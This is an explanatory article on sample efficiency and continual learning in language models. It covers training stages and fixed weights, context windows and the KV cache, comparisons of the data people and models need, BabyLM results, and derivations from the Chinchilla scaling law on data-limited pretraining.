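# Sample efficiency and continual learning in deployed AI systems

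## How AI models are trained, released and used

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Developers build a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit a very large body of text. After some further training, they release it with the weights fixed. Training takes far more examples than a person needs to acquire a comparable skill, so researchers call it sample-inefficient. Using the model does not change its weights, so unlike a new employee, it does not get better at a job by doing it. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

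### Tokens and pretraining

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. Before training, the developer fixes a vocabulary of tokens, usually 50,000 to 100,000 of them according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a mathematical review of these models. Common words such as "the" get their own tokens, as do frequent fragments such as "pre". For any sequence of tokens, the network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Krishnamurthy's toy example with a three-word vocabulary, the text "The dog chased" yields 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "ball" and 0.10 for "car".

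Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The training text itself supplies the right answer at every position, because the next token is already there, so a program can score each prediction automatically. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

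Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If the real text continued with "cat", the loss at that position is about 0.42; if it continued with "car", about 2.3. The training program then works out which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way ($\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step). It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

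### One model from pretraining to release

Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code and intermediate weights from every stage of its model's training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The larger version of the model has 32 billion weights and was trained in six stages.

| Stage | Training material | Time |
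|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, many with long written-out reasoning | about 2 days |
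| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems for the model to attempt | about 5 days |

Each stage starts from the weights the previous one left and updates all of them, with none set aside for knowledge, reasoning or manners. The stages differ in their training signal. Midtraining and long-context extension keep the next-token objective and change only the text. Supervised fine-tuning also keeps that objective, but the text consists of the kind of answers the developer wants. Preference tuning makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, compared with the model before this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at a problem instead of copying a supplied answer. A program scores the attempts, for example by running tests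 on code or comparing a number with the known solution, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ettinger and colleagues also used reinforcement learning for general chat, where no exact check exists.

Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Olmo 3 is small by current standards, but it was trained in the usual way. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists the same six stages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger model, with 552 billion weights in its main network, that was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as Olmo 3. Pretraining was followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then by distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of another.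 DeepSeek's engineers claim no new algorithm for these later stages and focused on the data.

The updates stop when the model is released. The developer saves the weights to a file, and the computers that run the model only read from that file. In the notation above, $\theta$ becomes a constant and only the $x$'s vary. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, points out that a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change the weights. It also gives a reason to keep the weights fixed: if every piece of feedback changed them, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually erode its original training.

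Developers can update a model by resuming training from its existing weights, so the same explainer goes too far in claiming that they must retrain it on everything it has already learned. After releasing Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1. However, new training can damage old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

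### The context window and the KV cache

With the weights fixed, only the text that goes into the model can make it behave differently from one occasion to the next. To generate an answer, the software feeds the model the tokens so far, draws the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at one time, and text outside it has no direct influence on what comes next. The window has to hold the product's standing instructions, any documents, the conversation and the answer in progress. Olmo 3 had a window of 8,192 tokens in pretraining and about 65,000 after the long-context stage. Leading commercial models have reached a million, and *MosaicKV* (2026) cites Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as examples.

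Text in the context window influences the model's output through a mechanism called attention. In each layer of the network, every token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) summarizes the key as the token's identity and the value as its content. The newest token also gets a query. The network compares that query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A token far back in the conversation can therefore affect the next word if its key closely matches the query.

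The keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new word. That store is the KV cache, and it grows with each token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

$$B = 2 \, L \, n_{kv} \, d_h \, s \, w$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value sets per layer, $d_h$ the length of each key or value, $s$ the number of tokens and $w$ the bytes per number; the 2 counts keys and values. For Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens needs 328, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's own weights occupy.

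Engineers have greatly reduced the memory needed per token. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take up less than one gigabyte. That part still grows linearly, though, and every conversation has its own cache.

The KV cache is computed entirely from the text and the model's weights, so it is not a memory of what the model has learned. If the cache is deleted, the software can rebuild it by processing the same text again. DeepSeek keeps caches on disk or in ordinary computer memory so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. This saves computing time but adds no information that the text lacked.

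### What remains on Tuesday

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three places where an AI system can keep what it has acquired: the weights, an outside store, and the context window. An example shows how they differ. On Monday a user asks an assistant for a weekly report, and the assistant writes the date as 10/5/2026. The user replies that dates should read "5 October 2026".

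After a user corrects a model's dates, the model will probably get them right for the rest of that conversation. The correction takes up perhaps a dozen tokens in the context window (about four megabytes of KV cache on Llama-3-70B), and the model applies it to each new date through attention, without any change to its weights.

Whether the correction still works on Tuesday depends on how the user comes back. If they reopen Monday's conversation, the software feeds in the transcript again and the correction still works, as long as the transcript fits. If the software has replaced a long transcript with a summary, a step called compaction, the correction's effect depends on whether the summary kept the instruction. Hou and colleagues warn that a summary can undo a hard-won improvement without anyone noticing, because it leaves out the reason for the improvement. If the user opens a new conversation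 in a product that stores nothing, the model has no record of the correction. The same weights process the same sort of request, so the model is as likely to write 10/5/2026 as it was on Monday morning.

A product can close that gap by storing information outside the model. On Monday it writes a line such as "dates as 5 October 2026" to a file or database, and on Tuesday it places that line in the context window before the model generates anything. According to Transformer, Claude appears to remember its users because the product saves chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult like an attached file. Writing such a line takes almost no computing resources, and the user can read, edit or delete it.

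But the note has no effect until it is back in the context window. If a product pastes in all its notes every time, each new note takes up more of the window. According to *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026), the text to process grows in proportion to the number of notes added, whereas a search that fetches a bounded number of notes keeps it constant. The search may miss the right note, however, and the note may be too vague. For example, "dates as 5 October 2026" doesn't make clear whether the rule covers file names.

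The correction will not change the model's weights by Tuesday. It could reach them only if the developer collected the conversation and used it in training, and Krishnamurthy puts the usual interval between such updates at weeks to months. It would then affect every user, including the Americans who prefer 10/5/2026. To avoid this, a developer can train a small set of additional weights for one customer and leave the main ones alone. This add-on takes about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer, but someone still has to prepare the data and run the training.

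Hou and colleagues argue that storing knowledge in a model's weights gives the most stable recall. What a model has learned in training needs no search and takes up no room in the context window. A date format is easy to record in a note, but an experienced accountant's judgement about which invoices look wrong may not be. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of updating a system on tasks that arrive in sequence, and concludes that some changes in the world require new weights while material outside the model can handle others.

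Whether the assistant has "learned" the date format therefore depends on what "assistant" means. The system, which includes the model, its notes and the software around it, has changed, but the model itself, meaning the weights, has not.

### Sample efficiency and continual learning

Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data or experience. For a fixed task and performance measure, let $n(p)$ be the smallest number of examples after which the learner reaches level $p$. Learner A is more sample-efficient than learner B at that level if $n_A(p) < n_B(p)$. A comparison has to include the level, because the learner that improves faster at first may reach a lower final level. It also has to include the unit, which can be tokens, labelled examples, attempts at a game or hours of practice.

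Comparisons between real models are usually harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 comes close to Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3.1 scores higher than Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest (78.1 against 70.9) but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (57.5 against 67.3). The two models also had different training data, so the lower token count may be due as much to better-chosen text as to more efficient learning.

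Continual learning is the acquisition of new knowledge and skills in sequence, over a long time, without losing the old ones. In the formal version that Hou and colleagues give, tasks $1, 2, \ldots, K$ arrive one after another, each with its own data distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$ and loss $\mathcal{L}_i$. At task $k$ the learner has little or no access to the earlier data, and it must nevertheless keep the total expected loss on everything so far low:

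$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\left[\mathcal{L}_i\right]$$

This sum does not count examples, and $n(p)$ does not refer to earlier tasks, so a system can have either property without the other. One system might learn the date format from a single correction but lose it as soon as it learned to format invoices, while another might never lose anything but need a million corrections to get the dates right.

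Sample efficiency has two meanings for a language model, depending on which examples are counted. During training, the examples are the trillions of tokens used to update the model's weights. Within a session, they are whatever the user puts in the context window, and one may be enough for the model to improve at a task. This improvement, which leaves the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. Because a model can be very inefficient in training and very efficient in context, any claim that AI systems learn faster or slower than people needs to specify which examples it counts.

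Continual learning needs a similar distinction. Krishnamurthy applies the term to the updates that a provider makes centrally every few weeks or months. Hou and colleagues likewise treat successive versions of a model as a continual-learning problem, one that the developer faces between releases, since each round of training can erode the results of the last. On-the-job learning is narrower, because the system must improve from the work it does after release, including its own mistakes. Hou and colleagues count a system as learning in this way only if something from its effort on one question carries over to later questions. Spending longer on a question may produce a better answer, but that alone does not meet the test. By this standard Olmo 3.1 was an ordinary new release. Its extra 21 days of training continued the developers' own run on their own problems, and a user who had spent those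 weeks correcting Olmo 3's dates would have had to correct Olmo 3.1's as well.

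## How much less data people need, and why

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, estimates that frontier models train on close to a million times as much language as a person takes in before adulthood. His estimate, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes 210 million words, close to the 200 million tokens he uses. He compares this with a training corpus of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Taking 10 trillion and 100 trillion as the two ends, the ratio is smaller than a million:

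$$\frac{10^{13}}{2\times10^{8}} = 50{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{14}}{2\times10^{8}} = 500{,}000$$

A million-fold gap would require training a model on 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion, which gives a ratio of 225,000. The human figure is also uncertain and may be too high. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post that disputes most of the gap, cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million adult words a year, while Patel's rate implies nearly 12 million.

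The ratio also divides everything the model read by everything the person heard, regardless of how much each learned. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, according to the psychologist Michael Frank (2023), which gives a ratio of only 2,500. Developers used more text for later models because this kept improving the results, so the 90-fold increase in the ratio from GPT-3 to DeepSeek's model does not mean that learning became 90 times less efficient. The models also learned more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any one person knows.

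### Driving and robot arms

Patel's other examples are physical skills. He estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. Some places require more. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* mentions a requirement of 50 supervised hours in Florida. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation.

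Patel claims that a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude remains even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At the same assumed speed, Waymo's road miles amount to 6.7 million hours of driving, only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. So the claim holds for Tesla, but it holds for Waymo only if several billion simulated miles also count. Neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive.

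Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a better case for the gap in a comment on the LessWrong post. Nobody can train a general learning algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add 30 hours in a car, and get a competent driver. He argues that anyone who could would have done so, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The person who replied to him concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but attributes much of the problem to the small models that fit in a car's computer. They estimate a 60% chance, approximately, that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving would still be about 350 times a Florida teenager's practice.

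The robot example is harder to check because Patel gives no source for his figures. He writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. The operator already knows how to see, plan and handle objects, and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, which is a much smaller task than the robot's. The example does suggest that hardware isn't the main obstacle, at least where a robot can do useful work under human control.

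### Evolution, the senses and the choice of unit

Defenders of current models often object that evolution did a person's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 GB, which allows a full byte for each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs. But each base pair is one of four possibilities and carries two bits, so the capacity is

$$3\times10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6\times10^{9} \text{ bits} = 0.75 \text{ GB}$$

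The correction strengthens his reply. At one byte per weight, 0.75 GB would hold 750 million weights, about a fortieth as many as Olmo 3 has, and Patel says frontier models take up terabytes. The genome cannot contain a pretrained network of that size, but it can contain something more compact, such as a wiring plan or a set of drives that determine what an infant pays attention to. Patel thinks that evolution found good settings and objectives for learning.

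He adds that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data to learn a new skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria. The LessWrong post counters that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. Both observations can be true because training on the experts' examples changes the model's weights, while the documentation only enters its context window.

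Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that counting all the senses might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a far larger estimate in 2024. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second per fiber and 16,000 waking hours, and found that a four-year-old had received over 50 times as much data as a large text corpus contained. The LessWrong post uses a lower rate of about 10 bits a second per fiber, based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, and allows for the overlap between the two eyes. By age 12, the child has still received more data than the text corpus contains.

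| What is counted | Person | Model | Which gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | Model, by 50,000–500,000 times |
| All senses as tokens, to adulthood | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | Model, by 100–10,000 times |
| Signal from the eyes, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits (40 trillion tokens of text) | Person, by 15 times |

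The last two rows give enormously different figures for the same senses. The child's visual signal would equal 600 trillion tokens at the four bits per token used for the text. Much of that signal is repetition, as when a child looks at the same wall for an hour, and there is no agreed way to discount the repetition. Byrnes also points out that a comparison that includes a child's vision should include the images in a model's training data.

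Patel and Byrnes both argue that the extra data from the senses cannot be what makes people smart, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, makes the more guarded claim that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often reason normally about unfamiliar problems.

How much this proves depends on how much data the remaining senses supply. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he didn't double-check the figure. If he is right, a blind child receives at most about a seventh as many bits as the text corpus contains. The LessWrong post's guess is that the other senses together roughly double the total. If so, a blind child still receives more data than the model. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language,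 but gives no estimate of the actual number, and a child in a signing household sees language all day.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that takes these complications into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from both. In simplified form:

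$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

By this definition, a developer cannot make a system more intelligent just by using more data to increase its skill, or by building the skill in. The 200 million words count as experience, and whatever evolution supplied counts as priors. The formula can't score a person because nobody can quantify human priors, but it does show why a ratio of word counts doesn't measure relative intelligence.

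### Models with a child's share of words

Researchers can avoid some of this accounting by giving a model only as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The larger 2025 corpus contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million of other dialogue (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Since 2025, the rules have limited each model to the equivalent of ten passes through its corpus.

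The results look good on grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and a model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winners of the first contest outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) put the best BLiMP score at 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for individual people.

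The difference is larger for rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is asleep is old" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. Bazin and colleagues found that small models hardly beat chance at forming such questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. They cite evidence that children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Children also hear each sentence once, while most of the models were trained on each sentence three to ten times.

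The models' knowledge of the world lags even further behind. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the top score in this year's 100-million-word track on EWoK, a test of basic facts about objects, people and space, was 59.54%. Guessing gives about 50%. For the 10-million-word track, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten leading entries as of September 8, including their own first-place entry. These models scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%.

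Progress has also been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the strongest baseline, an updated version of the previous year's winner. The top model in Yang and colleagues' list scores 42.25 overall, only 0.45 points above the best entry from another team.

Charpentier and colleagues also looked into testing the models with prompts instead of fine-tuning them for each task. They concluded that models trained on so little text cannot do robust in-context learning, and cited evidence that the internal mechanisms for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank observes that by middle childhood people quickly master new games and devices, with far less data than even the smallest large language models use. A small model can thus come close to a child in grammar and still lack the in-context learning that lets large models adapt quickly.

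### Learning words from a head camera

Text omits what a child sees while hearing a word. Vong and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model on 60 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. The model turns each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not. If "ball" is often said when a round object is in view, the word and the object end up with similar lists. The trained model could match words to pictures from the child's own recordings and to photographs of objects it had never seen. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech.

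*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. It tested whether models could match a word to the right one of four photographs, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model scored 81.6%, but its visual system had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Models whose vision came only from the children's videos stayed above chance given enough data but did far worse, so the experiment has not shown that a child's recordings are enough on their own.

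Children's advantage over the model is smaller than the word counts suggest. A one-year-old has been awake for about 4,000 hours, longer than all the recordings combined, and recognizes few of the test words. During their second year, children improve much faster than the model does as its data grow. By the time they start to catch up, they have spent more than a year seeing and handling things, and Frank and colleagues conclude that this kind of word learning requires good visual representations first.

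### Explanations of human efficiency

Infants may start with some of what they need. According to Transformer, newborns only minutes old prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face, a preference that would direct their attention to people from the start. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must also have innate constraints on grammar, because the sentences they hear fit infinitely many sets of rules. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results do not refute him, since the models fail on the constructions he had in mind, but do not treat those failures as proof of innate grammar. Inborn drives such as curiosity could also help. Byrnes doubts that they explain much and expects the answer to be a learning algorithm that plans with a model of the world.

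Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman put such models at the center of their explanation in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argue that people explain what they see in terms of objects, causes and other people's goals, and build new concepts by recombining familiar parts. Someone who understands wheels, motors and steering can guess how a new vehicle works after seeing one example. An experiment with a simple video game offers some support. When researchers disguised the game's objects, people's time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. This shows how much people rely on what they already know about objects, but not whether that knowledge is innate or learned in infancy.

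People can also choose what to learn next. A child can ask about something she doesn't understand, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that well-chosen examples could in theory account for the entire gap, but that the data children actually choose is unimpressive.

Parents and teachers choose some of what children learn from. In Frank and colleagues' recordings, only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the frame, according to an automatic rating. Training on just those utterances raised the best model's score from 81.6% to 88.8%, so a parent who names what a child is looking at supplies far more useful data than background talk does. Deliberate lessons seem to matter less. BabyLM entrants have often tried presenting text in order of difficulty, without consistent gains, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*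 (2026) notes that no model trained with feedback from a larger teacher model outperformed those trained on text alone. Frequent speech to children also isn't essential everywhere. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech directed at them and still learn to talk.

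## Whether larger and better pretrained models learn from less data

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that even an unlimited number of weights would reduce the data a model needs only about tenfold. He bases this on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. He is responding to the argument that, if larger models need fewer examples, a brain-sized model might need far fewer than today's. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights by his estimate.

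### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the law in 2022, after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then built a model called Chinchilla, which gave the law its name:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because no one can predict every next word. The other two terms are the loss added by having finite weights and finite text. $A$ and $B$ scale these terms, and the exponents set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. With the original exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, doubling the weights cuts the loss added by finite weights by 21%, and doubling the text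 cuts the loss added by finite text by 18%.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a plot and refitted the formula. The original fit was poor because the fitting software had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the exponents. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.3478 and $\beta$ at 0.3658. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the new fit gives a loss of 1.97. Only 0.081 of that comes from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited data.

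### What unlimited weights would save

Patel doesn't show his calculation, but it is short. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget, 1% more weights means 1% fewer tokens. That trade lowers the size penalty by about $\alpha$ percent and raises the data penalty by about $\beta$ percent. A model is compute-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest loss its budget allows, when the two changes cancel out:

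$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and together they come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. If $N$ now grows without limit, the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to the same total without changing the loss. Let $D'$ be the smaller number of tokens at which it does so:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

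The original exponents give a data saving of 8.5 times, and the re-estimated ones give 7.1 times. Moving both re-estimated exponents up or down together by their standard error of 0.02 gives a saving between 6.4 and 8.0 times. Dividing even the low estimate of the language gap between people and models, 50,000 times, by 8.5 leaves a gap of nearly 6,000 times.

Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true of $A$, $B$ and $E$, which drop out, but much smaller exponents would change it. If both were 0.1, the saving would be a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

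The saving also depends on how much text per weight the original model was trained on. Developers often train a model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on 172 tokens per weight. Under the re-estimated law, its size penalty is 0.107 and its data penalty is 0.046, so unlimited weights would cut the text needed by a factor of 27 rather than seven. The model would still need 200 billion tokens, a thousand times what Patel allows for a person. The factor of 27 is rough, because Olmo 3 was trained on 11 times as much text as any run used to fit the law.

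### Where the derivation could fail

The exponents describe transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that are trained to predict the next token. A different architecture or training objective could have different exponents. Patel makes this point when he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The derivation also applies the law where the evidence for it is weakest. Patel's hypothetical case is an enormous model trained on little text. The runs closest to it were the five with the fewest tokens per weight. These had unusually high losses, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit.

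Because the law adds the two penalties, it implies that extra text lowers a large model's loss by as much as a small one's. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when text is scarce, a large model gains more from extra text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) also found that the law's errors were largest where model size and data were most out of balance. It corrects the law by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power. The formula for the saving stays the same, because the penalties still balance the same way at the optimum, but it needs the new law's exponents. At frontier scale, the two laws' recommended numbers of tokens per weight differ by a factor of 100.

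*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a more favorable check of Chinchilla, confirms its advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. That advice is for ordinary training runs, though, and offers little evidence about a model of unlimited size. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

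### Training when text is scarce

The law treats every training token as new, but a developer who runs short of text can make several passes over it, called epochs. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as training on fresh text, and that meaningful gains continued to roughly 16 epochs and ended at 40, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

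Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models on $U$ different tokens for several epochs, so that each model saw $D$ tokens in total. They then looked up how many fresh tokens, $U_{eq}$, a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. The average value of a repeated token is

$$\eta = \frac{U_{eq}-U}{D-U}$$

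which is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they are worthless. In the second epoch, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. After eight epochs it was about 0.65 for models that had seen 300 tokens per weight in total, but zero or less for those that had seen only five.

When the training text stayed the same, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A larger model can memorize more of its training text, which lowers the loss on that text but not on new text, a problem called overfitting. With an ordinary training recipe, adding weights without adding text therefore eventually makes a model worse, and the saving Patel calculated can't be achieved.

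Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a way around this. They gave their models only 200 million tokens, by coincidence Patel's figure for a person, and set no limit on computing power. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that continually pulls the weights toward zero and so discourages memorization. The best value was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models did better again, and the loss followed

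$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions of weights. By this formula, going from 1.4 billion weights to an unlimited number would lower the loss by less than 0.04. Almost all the benefit of size had already arrived.

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement from ensembles, training several models separately from different random starting points and averaging their outputs. Five models of 1.4 billion weights matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that figure to 5.17 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model with 300 million weights, trained partly on text that an ensemble of eight had generated, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

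Several groups have improved on these methods in 2026. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens in the model's input during training. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, beyond the gain from strong weight decay. With 100 million tokens of text, an earlier recipe reached its best loss of 3.35 at a modest computing budget and got worse at larger ones. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, brought the loss below 3.20 by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to each model's size and adding ensembles.

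*q0* (2026) uses the rules of Slowrun, a contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on computing power. Even without its new methods, the paper's baseline matches a reference model trained on a billion tokens.

| Method | Unique text | Saving in data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times | Standard recipe with repetition |
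| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | Standard recipe with repetition |
| Kim and colleagues, unlimited models and size | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times (extrapolated) | Standard recipe with repetition |
| Xu and colleagues, hidden tokens | 200–400 million tokens | About 1.3 times (extrapolated) | Strong weight decay |
| *q0*, baseline | 100 million tokens | About 10 times | Slowrun reference models |

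These savings cannot simply be multiplied together, because the methods overlap and the comparisons differ. The tenfold figure looks best partly because the Slowrun reference does very badly with little text, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens compared with 3.05 at a billion.

It is also uncertain how far the savings extend. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict a constant advantage beyond that, but they call their curves noisy. Their curves level off at a loss of about 1.9, while the one Xu and colleagues fitted levels off at 0.3, even though both groups took their text from the same collection.

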